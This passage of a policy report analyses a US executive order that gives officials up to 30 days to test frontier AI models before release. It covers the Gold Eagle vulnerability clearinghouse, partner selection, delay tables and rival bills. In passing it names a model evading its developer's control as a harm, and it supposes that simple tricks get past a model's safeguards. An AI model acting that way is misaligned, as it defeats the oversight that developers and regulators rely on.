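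A review helps defenders only if someone repairs the flaws that the model finds. The order's clearinghouse, which the administration announced in July as Gold Eagle, is meant to organise those repairs. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury hosts it with help from the Pentagon and Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Critical infrastructure companies and open-source software providers also take part.

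Suppose several organisations use new models to scan the same popular program and send in 400 reports. Many will describe the same flaw in different words, and some will describe flaws that do not exist. Gold Eagle's software helps staff check the reports and merge the duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that a case is then opened for reports that meet the usual standards in VINCE, the system CISA uses to coordinate with the makers of the affected software. The makers write the patches, and Gold Eagle passes information about the most urgent ones to the people who need to install them.

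When this system launched, the White House (2026) announced that participants could receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures for flaws repaired. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the administration's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

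That help would be useful because finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs (2026) that coordination does not create the engineers or the "maintenance windows" that organisations need to install fixes. A hospital, for example, may have to wait for a quiet night to restart a system. If a team of volunteers can repair ten flaws a week, 100 new reports will keep it busy for ten weeks, whether officials had the model for 14 days or 90. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, but his agency's workforce has shrunk by about a third during Trump's second term, according to Mitchell's report on the May draft.

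The order creates the review and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in separate sections, and no clause requires officials to send the clearinghouse the flaws they find while testing a covered model. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. A developer that joins the review to help defenders could ask officials to promise to report the flaws by a deadline, with a narrow list of exceptions.

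Private companies face a different problem, because the reports they share could later be used against them. Ropes & Gray warned that litigants might subpoena the clearinghouse's records. A report that a company received and ignored would be valuable evidence for a customer suing over stolen data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert published early that month by the law firm Wiley Rein, recommended that participants consider contractual protections in case the Act lapsed or did not fully cover Gold Eagle.

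### Choosing the trusted partners

After the window, the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Under the order, developers and the government choose these partners together "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order does not define a trusted partner, list qualifications, or limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else. According to Axios, people briefed on the August framework still could not tell who would qualify, or whether foreign governments might.

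The order's stated purpose suggests giving access to two kinds of organisation. The companies and volunteer groups that write widely used software can repair a flaw at its source for all their users, and the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals know which systems they must keep running. Elsewhere, the order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law takes this as a sign of concern that AI-assisted attacks will do the most harm to poorly equipped operators. But a small hospital may have nobody who can use a frontier model to search for flaws, and it might gain more if the supplier of its records system had access.

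Before the June order existed, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies, but not the public, early access to Mythos. The project showed that a developer can give defenders a head start without a government review window. It also showed how hard it is for a developer to make such decisions without government involvement, because the White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from letting more companies in. Under the order, developers and officials would at least discuss beforehand which companies get access.

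Restricted access, as in Glasswing, also puts those left out at a disadvantage. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State complained to SC Media that AI laboratories already limit their best tools to a few companies and agencies, and that the order reinforces this. Attackers meanwhile use whatever tools they can get. His objection is strongest for independent researchers and small security firms, which find many of the flaws that large companies miss. Giving them access would also make it harder to keep the model from attackers, so whether to do so depends on how well a developer can check applicants and monitor what they do.

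The more common objection is that officials could use the choice of partners to favour some firms over others. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* makes this argument, using "chokepoint" to mean a place where whoever controls access to something can reward allies and punish enemies. It argues that the government and a few large developers could keep the best models within a favoured group, possibly for good, and write the rules for joining it. It notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach the agencies and try to get selected.

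People with quite different politics share the worry. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, praises the order for rejecting licensing but is uneasy about officials selecting partners. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues report that policy analysts warn the administration could use the process against companies that fall out of favour.

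Hayes and colleagues also explain when the choice would affect competition. No bank falls behind the others if they all have to wait another month for a model, but if one bank gets it early and uses it to improve its products, its rivals fall behind. The harm therefore depends on what partners may do with the model. A partner that may only search its own software for flaws gains some security but little commercial advantage, whereas a partner with unrestricted use gains both. The order does not limit partners to defensive work, and its reference to "secure innovation" could cover many other uses.

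The administration's reply is that it is not "in the business of picking winners and losers", as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on 6 May. But she was writing about AI policy in general, almost a month before Trump signed the order, and a statement of intent gives a rejected company no grounds for appeal. A better reply, based on the text of the order, is that developers share in the choice, the scheme is voluntary, and its stated aim is to protect infrastructure. Without the order, developers would still choose early users, as Anthropic did, and a private company has no duty to treat applicants fairly either.

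That reply answers the claim that the order created favouritism, but not the claim that it adds a new kind. A developer that picks its best customers is making a business decision, but an official who helps to pick them also awards contracts and enforces laws, so a company may find it hard to refuse his suggestions. The government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 gives companies a reason to take this risk seriously, although no public evidence shows that officials have used partner selection in this way.

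Published criteria would remove much of the problem. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a company that officials turned down could cite the criteria to contest the decision. The criteria would not reveal the secret benchmark. Officials would still have some discretion, since more organisations would qualify than a developer could safely supply, but they would have to use it within known rules.

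### When the result is bad

Suppose the testers find on day 24 that the model can break into a well-defended network without help, and that a few simple tricks get past its safeguards. The order contains no instructions for this case. Hayes and colleagues point out that the order gives the government no authority to delay or block a release and sets no penalty for a developer that opts out. If the window ends without an agreement, the developer may release the model.

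Officials knew about the gap before the scheduled signing. On 20 May, Mitchell reported, citing people familiar with the draft, that the order would postpone the question of what to do if officials judged a model dangerous. Some officials had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, which would have let them withhold contracts from developers that refused. The order that Trump signed neither answered the question nor included the contract condition, and it left the decision about release to the developer.

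The developer can strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test, give the model to defenders for longer before the public gets it, or release it on the planned date. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the CAISI agreements. This works well when engineers can fix the problem in a few days, as they often can with a trick that defeats a filter. But they can't quickly remove a general skill at hacking, because it comes largely from the same ability that makes the model good at writing software.

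The government also has options outside the order. It can warn the operators of exposed systems or ask the developer for more time. It can also press harder, as the White House reportedly did over access to Mythos, although that would be closer to de facto licensing. Cooper and colleagues add that a company that declined testing could face criticism if its model later caused harm. The same would surely apply to a company that took part, received a warning and released the model anyway, at least if the warning became public, which a strict nondisclosure agreement might prevent.

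The order doesn't require officials to write a report on what they find in the window, or to show one to the developer. It only lets them share assessments "as appropriate", in the clause about the benchmark. Just Security also asks what happens to the government's access after the window. Access could end on day 30, the two sides could agree to extend it, or they could decide never to release the model to the public.

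A developer and the agencies could settle most of this in advance. They could agree that officials will deliver written findings by day 20, that the developer will reply within five days, and that certain results, such as the one on day 24, will lead to a second test of the repaired model. The developer would still make the final decision, but only after receiving the findings, and it would have to record its reasons.

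## Setting the length: 14, 30 or 90 days

The June order's 30-day limit resulted from bargaining. Some companies reportedly wanted 14 days, but that figure may have been an example more than a formal proposal, since *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by Gold and Holmes for CNN, refers to a shorter period "such as 14 days".

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites one unnamed source who credits David Sacks with getting the window cut to 30 days. The source also credits him with keeping the scheme voluntary, but the May draft was already voluntary, so the account may exaggerate his role. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's briefing, treats the 30-day window as a compromise between the administration's national security officials and its opponents of regulation. Neither article mentions an estimate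 of how long the tests take.

### When the window opens and closes

The window closes when trusted partners get the model, so the public waits for the window plus the partner period, which neither text limits. A 30-day window followed by 75 days with partners keeps the public waiting for 105 days, one day longer than a 90-day window followed by two weeks with partners. Both partner periods are realistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks with selected organisations in the summer of 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos to its first partners in April and, according to Mondaq, widened the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on 2 June, still without a public release. Anthropic had chosen to do this before any order existed, so it would be wrong to blame such a wait entirely on government review.

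The start of the window is much less certain. Suppose a developer asks on 1 March whether its model is covered, the NSA Director answers on 10 March, and the testers get a working connection on 15 March. A 30-day window would then end on 31 March, 9 April or 14 April, depending on which event opens it. The two-week difference is as long as the entire window some companies wanted. The White House text also sets no deadline for the NSA Director's answer, so if the window opens only with that answer, nothing limits how long a developer could wait for the window to start.

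The phrase "before they plan to release" leaves unclear whether the two sides count back from the developer's planned date or forward from the first day of access. If the connection fails for five days, counting back means the testers lose those days and the release date stands, while counting forward means they keep their full 30 days and the release slips. The wording fits counting back better because it ties the window to the developer's own plan, but it would still be sensible to settle the point in the access agreement.

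"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offers ten days is within the terms of the order. The windows are in calendar days, so 14 days contain ten working days, 30 days about 21 and 90 days about 64, not counting public holidays as days off.

De Mooy argues that the GPT-5.6 release showed how little anyone had defined about when the clock starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it runs out. She wants a fixed maximum, with release as the default when it expires. Without such a default, the number of days means little, because officials can turn a 30-day window into a 90-day one by getting two 30-day extensions. She would also require officials to end each review with one of five decisions, explained in writing. They could let the release proceed, let it proceed with conditions, limit the deployment, delay it for a set period to gather more evidence, or restrict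 it under a named legal authority.

### Calculating the added delay

A review postpones release only when it outlasts the work that the developer still has to do. A developer with a nearly finished model normally has safety tests to run, servers to prepare and a launch to organise, and officials can test the model in the same weeks. The added delay is therefore:

**added delay = the larger of zero and (window + time to fix findings − time the developer would have spent before release anyway)**

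The developer's own time starts the day the window opens, and "release" here means release to trusted partners. The time to fix findings includes only repairs that officials' findings require and that continue after the window closes.

Suppose a developer has 45 days of its own testing left and can run all of it in parallel with the government's. If officials find nothing to fix, a 14-day or 30-day window ends before the developer is ready and adds no delay, while a 90-day window adds 45 days. If officials find problems that take another two weeks to repair, the totals rise to 28, 44 and 104 days. The 30-day window plus repairs still ends one day before the developer's own testing does, but the 90-day window plus repairs adds 59 days.

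The result depends heavily on the assumption of 45 days. The table repeats the calculation for a developer that submits its model with only 20 days of work left, and for one that must stop its own testing while officials have the model.

| Developer's position | Fixes after the window | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days of work left, in parallel | None | 0 days added | 0 | 45 |
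| 45 days of work left, in parallel | 14 days | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| 20 days of work left, in parallel | None | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 days of work left, in parallel | 14 days | 8 | 24 | 84 |
| No work possible in parallel | None | 14 | 30 | 90 |
| No work possible in parallel | 14 days | 28 | 44 | 104 |

The timing of officials' report matters almost as much as the length of their testing. If they report only on the last day, all 14 days of repairs come after the window. If they report on day 20 of a 30-day window, ten of those days fall inside it and only four come after. A deadline for written findings can save a developer more than a week without reducing the government's testing time.

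### Sacks's claim about 30 days

In a post on the day Trump signed the order, quoted by NewsBusters, Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because it let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". He gave no figures, and he was defending a change he had reportedly negotiated. He is right about the developer with 45 days of parallel work, since a 30-day review followed by two weeks of repairs would fit within that time.

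A 30-day window delays release if the developer has less than 30 days of work left, and the government's advice to submit models close to public release makes that more likely. A company that follows this advice may have only 20 days of work left, so the window would add ten days, or 24 if the model needs repairs.

Waiting for the coverage decision could also use up the margin. If the NSA Director takes ten days to decide and those days do not count towards the 30, the decision, the window and two weeks of repairs take 54 days in total. The developer with 45 days of work would then release nine days late.

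The greatest threat to Sacks's claim is the limit on employees' access that Axios reported. If the limit applies only to government employees, the claim is unaffected. If it stops the developer's own staff from testing the model, they cannot do the parallel work the claim depends on, and every day of the window becomes a day of delay. A limit that only requires a log and a short list of authorised staff would do far less harm. A developer should find out which kind of limit the framework imposes before agreeing to a date.

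If no fixes are needed, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 eliminates the delay only for developers with between 30 and 90 days of parallel work left. Developers with more than 90 days left would have released on time under the May draft too. Those with fewer than 30 still release late, but 60 days sooner than they would have under that draft. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, was more cautious than Sacks and advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

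The same reasoning applies to the 14-day window that some companies wanted. For a developer with 45 days of parallel work and no more than 15 days of repairs, it saves no more time than a 30-day window. Companies that asked for about two weeks may have had less work left than that, cared more about leaks than delay, or started the bargaining with a low number.

### How many models officials would hold at once

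A longer window also means that the government has more models under review at once. By Little's law, a standard result in the study of queues, the average number under review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each model stays. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and Frazier and Rozenshtein used that count to ask whether CAISI could cope with a 90-day window. At that rate, about one model every 15 days, an average of six models would be under review with a 90-day window, two with 30 days and about one with 14.

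Those figures assume that every release goes to review. If only step-change models do, as Sacks said officials had agreed, the queue shrinks considerably.

| Models submitted in three months | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six (every release) | About 1 under review | 2 | 6 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

A figure of 0.3 means officials have a model to test on about three days in ten. The capacity objection is therefore serious for a 90-day window that covers every release, but weak for a 30-day window that covers only step changes. The NSA's threshold affects the queue as much as the length of the window does.

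If models arrive at random and officials have an average of two under review at once, they will have four or more on about one day in seven. Companies may also time their launches to answer a rival's, which would make such busy days more frequent.

A longer window makes it easier to review models that arrive at the same time. Worries about capacity tend to obscure this, but lengthening the window doesn't in itself add testing work. Suppose one team needs 12 days per model and can handle only one at a time. If two models arrive together, the team finishes the second on day 24, which is too late for a 14-day window but not for a 30-day one. Three at once would take 36 days and overrun the 30-day window as well. Six at once would take 72 days, which fits within a 90-day window with 18 days to spare, but the last models in the queue would sit untested for weeks. Hiring a second team would solve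 the same problem without making anyone wait.

A longer window increases the number of models that officials must protect at once. If six models are under review, officials need six sets of access lists and logs, and they may also have to guard six copies of weights that foreign spies would like to steal. Ninety days is also longer than some companies' product cycles. A developer that finishes a covered model every two months would have the next one ready a month before officials were due to finish reviewing the previous one. It would then have to decide whether to release the older model at all.

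### What a late release costs

The number of days alone is a poor measure of how much ground a company loses to a delay, because the loss also depends on how fast its rivals move. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. By current estimates, the leading model keeps first place for a median of seven weeks, and open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. The table compares possible delays with these figures, with four months taken as 120 days.

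| Added delay | Frontier progress in that time | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 points | 29% | 12% |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 61% | 25% |
| 45 days | 1.8 points | 92% | 38% |
| 59 days | 2.4 points | 120% | 49% |
| 90 days | 3.7 points | 184% | 75% |

The rows show added delay, not the length of the window. A 30-day window that fits inside the developer's own testing adds no delay. The 90-day window in the example with 45 days of parallel work adds 45 days, almost as long as a typical lead. If repairs take another two weeks, a model that would have led for the median period might be released after a rival had already overtaken it.

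These costs are upper bounds because they assume that only one company is delayed. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all release 30 days late, none of them loses ground to the other two. They still lose ground to companies outside the review, which include Chinese developers and, if the reported exemption holds, may include developers of open models. A company loses the most if it volunteers for a long review while its nearest competitor declines.

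Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day window would be "a real cost in a fast-moving race" and write that a company that takes part "ships later than one that doesn't". This would usually be true at 90 days, but not if the review adds no delay. They also mention the view that slower American development creates a "compounding" disadvantage. Whether delays compound depends on what the company can do while it waits. If its engineers can use the finished model to build the next one, each release may be 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow from one release to the next. If they can't use it during the review, each delay also pushes back the start of the next project, so the delays add up. Frazier and Rozenshtein still think the security benefits justify the delay.

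A longer review also costs companies income. Dean Ball argued in June, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay takes a week out of that period. If the period would have lasted 120 days and rivals catch up on a fixed date, a 30-day delay removes a quarter of it. If the rivals are also delayed by 30 days, the period starts later but keeps its length, and the company mainly loses the use of the money for a month. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against a review that only some competitors undergo, or one whose length nobody can predict.

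### The case for more time and the case for less

The usual argument for a long window is that it allows deeper tests. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order*, an article on the leaked draft, notes that 90 days would give the NSA and CISA substantial time to probe models before they reached commercial markets or allied governments. That is an advantage, but no government has published records showing what testers find in the second and third months that they miss in the first.

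Supporters of a longer window also want time to patch critical infrastructure. However, trusted partners get the model only after the window closes. Until then, the government can use the model to secure its own networks and can pass on flaws it finds, but a bank or a software company cannot use it to search its own systems. Extra days in the window delay that work unless they fall within the developer's own testing period. If the aim is to protect hospitals and power companies, it would make more sense to keep the window short and lengthen the partner period. Victoria Espinel, who leads the Business Software Alliance, a trade body for software and AI developers, praised the June order for a "phased approach" that gives priority to infrastructure and repairs, according to TechTarget.

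Open models limit how long defenders can benefit. Suppose an open model with similar skills appears four months after the closed one was originally due to reach its partners. With no added delay, the partners have about 120 days to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equivalent tool. A 45-day delay leaves them about 75. This assumes the delay doesn't affect open developers. If they depend on studying closed models after release, delaying the closed model may delay them too, and the partners lose less time.

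Supporters of a short window point first to the cost to developers. Trump told reporters in May that he thought the order "could've been a blocker", according to Gold and Holmes. This cost matters especially in a voluntary scheme, because a developer can refuse a review that costs it a month of sales, and officials then learn nothing about its model. A short window also leaves less time for secrets or weights to leak. But if the window is too short for officials to finish their tests, developers get a reassuring report that means little, and requests for extensions become more likely.

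The most useful evidence for choosing between 30 and 90 days would be the day on which testers made each serious finding. If nearly all the findings came within two weeks, there would be little reason to go beyond 30 days. If many came after day 40, a 30-day limit would end reviews too early. Officials could publish those days without describing the flaws. It would also help to know how much parallel work developers have left when they submit a model, how often findings lead to repairs that outlast the window, and how many models pass the threshold each year. Developers already know how much work they have left, at least for their own models.

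De Mooy wants the government to publish part of this information in yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. In her view, secrecy should protect technical findings, but not the existence or duration of a review. Figures on duration would be easy to misread, though, unless the records separated days of testing from days of waiting. In a 28-day review, the testers may have needed all 28 days, or they may have finished in ten and waited for a signature.

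Without such records, 30 days is easier to defend than 90 for running established tests on a nearly finished model. It usually causes little delay if the developer and officials can work in parallel, and it gives officials time to handle two models that arrive together. A 14-day window is better for developers that submit late and for small updates where officials only need to repeat earlier tests.

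A review can also allow more testing time without delaying the release if it starts earlier. A developer with 60 days of work left could give officials a near-final version immediately, which would give them two months to test. Officials would still have to repeat the main tests on the final version in the last week or two before release. This would go against the advice given at the August briefings and exceed the 30 days in the June order, so the developer would have to agree to it separately.

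## Review windows in other AI proposals and laws

The June order's 30-day review window falls in the middle of the range in other American proposals, from two weeks to 90 days. Only a few proposals set a review window. The European Union and the American states that regulate frontier models instead require developers to publish or report information about their models. Developers that have done so can release their models without waiting for a response.

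Windows of equal length can also serve different purposes. A 2024 Senate bill would have given officials 90 days to check a developer's own test results, and the power to ban the model afterwards. The 90 days in the May draft were for government access to the model itself, and the draft included no power to ban it.

### Two voluntary schemes

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) set out a plan for CAISI on 5 May, about two weeks before Trump called off the signing. Under the plan, a developer with a materially new model would let CAISI test it "two or three weeks prior to generally deploying" it. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell CISA, whose director could then use an existing emergency fund to help state and local governments and private companies prepare, for example by paying for checks of their systems.

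The director can use those powers only after finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably qualify. Although they do not make this point, the condition suits a short window because it is easier to call an attack imminent two weeks before a launch than three months before.

Ball and Frazier measure their review window back from general deployment, so a developer could give the model to selected partners while CAISI was still testing it. Under the June order, partners have to wait until the government's window has closed. Ball and Frazier's plan would therefore have let a programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing start on its own schedule. It would also rely on evaluations that CAISI had disclosed publicly, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified.

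Like Just Security, the plan expresses doubt that the President could make review compulsory by order alone. The closest existing power it identifies is in the Defense Production Act, which lets officials gather information from companies, for instance by inspecting their books and records. It also expresses doubt that this power would let officials make a company hand over a model.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would share frontier models with it "up to 30 days before release". He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded private body that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. He told Axios that he wanted the new body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*,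 2026).

A model's benchmark results would determine whether it counts as a frontier model, and the body would update its evaluations often, perhaps every quarter at first. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, including the open models that the August framework reportedly exempts. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. This would ease the shortage of funds that limits CAISI but make the body depend on the companies it examines. Hassabis's safeguards are federal oversight, independent experts on the board and, eventually, tests that the developers have not seen.

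Participation would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which would make the scheme a form of preclearance. Hassabis does not say whether the 30-day limit would still apply then, or whether a developer could release a model that the body had not finished testing. A developer could release its model despite a late review while the scheme was voluntary, but the delay could keep the model off the market once testing was compulsory.

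According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), two of his competitors, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, also want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, and favour a body that can limit access to any it considers too dangerous.

### Bills with a compulsory window

The most detailed compulsory window is in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced with four colleagues. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and equally large ones designed for fields such as biology or hacking. An announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes the bill as dealing only with extreme risks to national security from chemical, biological, radiological,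 nuclear and cyber threats. The bill lapsed when Congress ended its session about two weeks after its introduction.

The developer would have run the tests itself, using an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, and sent in the results with a written notice. The under secretary in charge could then have started a review. Officials would have scored the results against standard criteria, asked for more material if needed, and decided whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks. They would have had 90 days from accepting the notice, and another five days to tell the developer the outcome.

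If the safeguards were inadequate, the under secretary could prohibit deployment, with a written explanation. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, so a ban would have kept the model from trusted partners as well as the public.

A developer that received a ban could repair the model and ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to answer. Not counting time for repairs, two full reviews with their notices could take 190 days, nearly four times the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in first place, and an appeal after that would bring the total to 280 days.

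The bill also sets no deadline for accepting a notice, so officials could have delayed the start of the 90-day review. It bans the deployment of a prohibited model but does not expressly bar developers from releasing a model during the review. It also does not specify what happens if officials miss the 90-day deadline. The Secretary could have filled some of these gaps with regulations on timing. Without them, a cautious developer would wait for the review to end, but others might release a model on day ten and possibly have it banned on day 90.

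A 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would set a shorter period. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights, and details of how to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At that minimum, keeping the model available for a year would cost $36.5 million, which a leading developer could probably afford.

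Warner's bill guarantees officials at least three weeks with the model, while the June order sets a maximum of 30 days. The bill also requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, but the summary mentions no power to block a release after the review.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November that would make a 30-day NSA review compulsory. Their earlier proposal was milder. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that they announced a bill in September that would have NIST write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision.

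### Compulsory testing with no fixed window

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory without setting a review window. Its only 90-day period is the time the Department of Energy would have to set up the testing programme. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September.

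The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part in the programme and give officials whatever they needed for it, which could include code, training data and weights. The bill would ban anyone from deploying a system without meeting both duties, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The duties would apply once a company takes steps to start a training run, because the bill counts it as a developer from that point.

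The bill doesn't make clear when a developer has done enough to release its model. On a narrow reading, a developer has complied once it has joined the programme and answered every request, and it can release the model before officials finish testing. The bill contains no standard that a model must pass, which supports this reading. But officials could keep sending requests, or decide that a developer isn't participating until the tests are over. Few companies would risk $1 million a day to test the narrow reading in court. Although the bill gives officials no formal veto, they could delay a release for longer than they could under a law with a veto and a firm 30-day limit.

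In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) writes that the Chinese government designed its registration of algorithms as a light duty that applied after deployment, but that regulators later began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel opposes government review and presents this history as a warning. China has far fewer checks on its officials than the United States, so the case is better evidence of what regulators can do without a deadline than of what American agencies would do.

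The Hawley–Blumenthal programme is meant to gather evidence for a permanent system. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Bannon letter of May also called for mandatory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein read it as a sign of the deep suspicion of Silicon Valley among Trump's supporters. Accounts of the letter don't include a proposed number of days for the testing.

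Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has released a framework under which NIST would write safety standards and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. MeriTalk reports no time limit for the audits. It noted in October that Cantwell could chair the committee again if Democrats won the Senate. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majority at 56 to 44.

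An audit can delay a release just as a government test can. If a developer can't release a model without an audit that takes six weeks, it faces a six-week review window in practice. It may be able to start the audit earlier or hire a faster auditor, which it can't do with the NSA. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor might prefer a lenient one.

### Laws that require disclosure

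The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's computing threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission doesn't have to test the model or approve its release, though the Act lets it restrict or withdraw a model later.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code adds a report on the model's risks and safeguards, which signatories give to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the European market. It also calls for outside evaluators to have adequate access and time. Their work may lengthen a developer's preparations, but the developer does not have to wait for an official answer after filing the report.

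California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at the time of deployment. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, contains a similar requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also sets a 30-day deadline for developers to publish important changes to their safety frameworks.

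New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to SB 53. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a federal proposal that would override parts of such state laws. It lists the rules at stake as public disclosure of risks, outside audits and reports of critical incidents, none of which is a government review window. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state and international rules share four elements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk.

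California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess a model's risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy Committee, 2025). Like the laws that passed, it set no review window. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was reasonable, and been held accountable later if they judged badly.

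Disclosure has an advantage for developers, who can prepare a report while they finish the model. It helps defenders less, because a bank that reads about a model's hacking capabilities on launch day learns of the danger at the same time as attackers.

### Powers to stop a model

Several 2026 proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without first reviewing every new one. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have independent organisations assess developers under a government licence. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) excludes information from what it counts as a risk if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form.

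*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a federal court procedure for blocking unsafe models and government auditors who could test companies' products. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce their bill within a week. MeriTalk reports that senators then left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

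Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained, sets out such a procedure in more detail. Independent evaluators would assess developers periodically and would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. According to Business Today, the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

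A developer under this scheme would not routinely have to wait, so its rivals could not gain from a delay. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own, so the draft would remove the kind of informal pressure that the White House reportedly put on Anthropic over Mythos. But officials could seldom meet the standard. Even UK AISI's results for Mythos are far from proof of an imminent billion-dollar loss. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

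### The proposals side by side

A dash in the table means public accounts give no detail. "None" in the length column means officials have no set period to review a model before release.

| Proposal or law | Trigger | Start of the clock | Length | Default at expiry | Reviewer | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier | Materially new capability | Counted back from general deployment | Two or three weeks | Release | CAISI | Yes |
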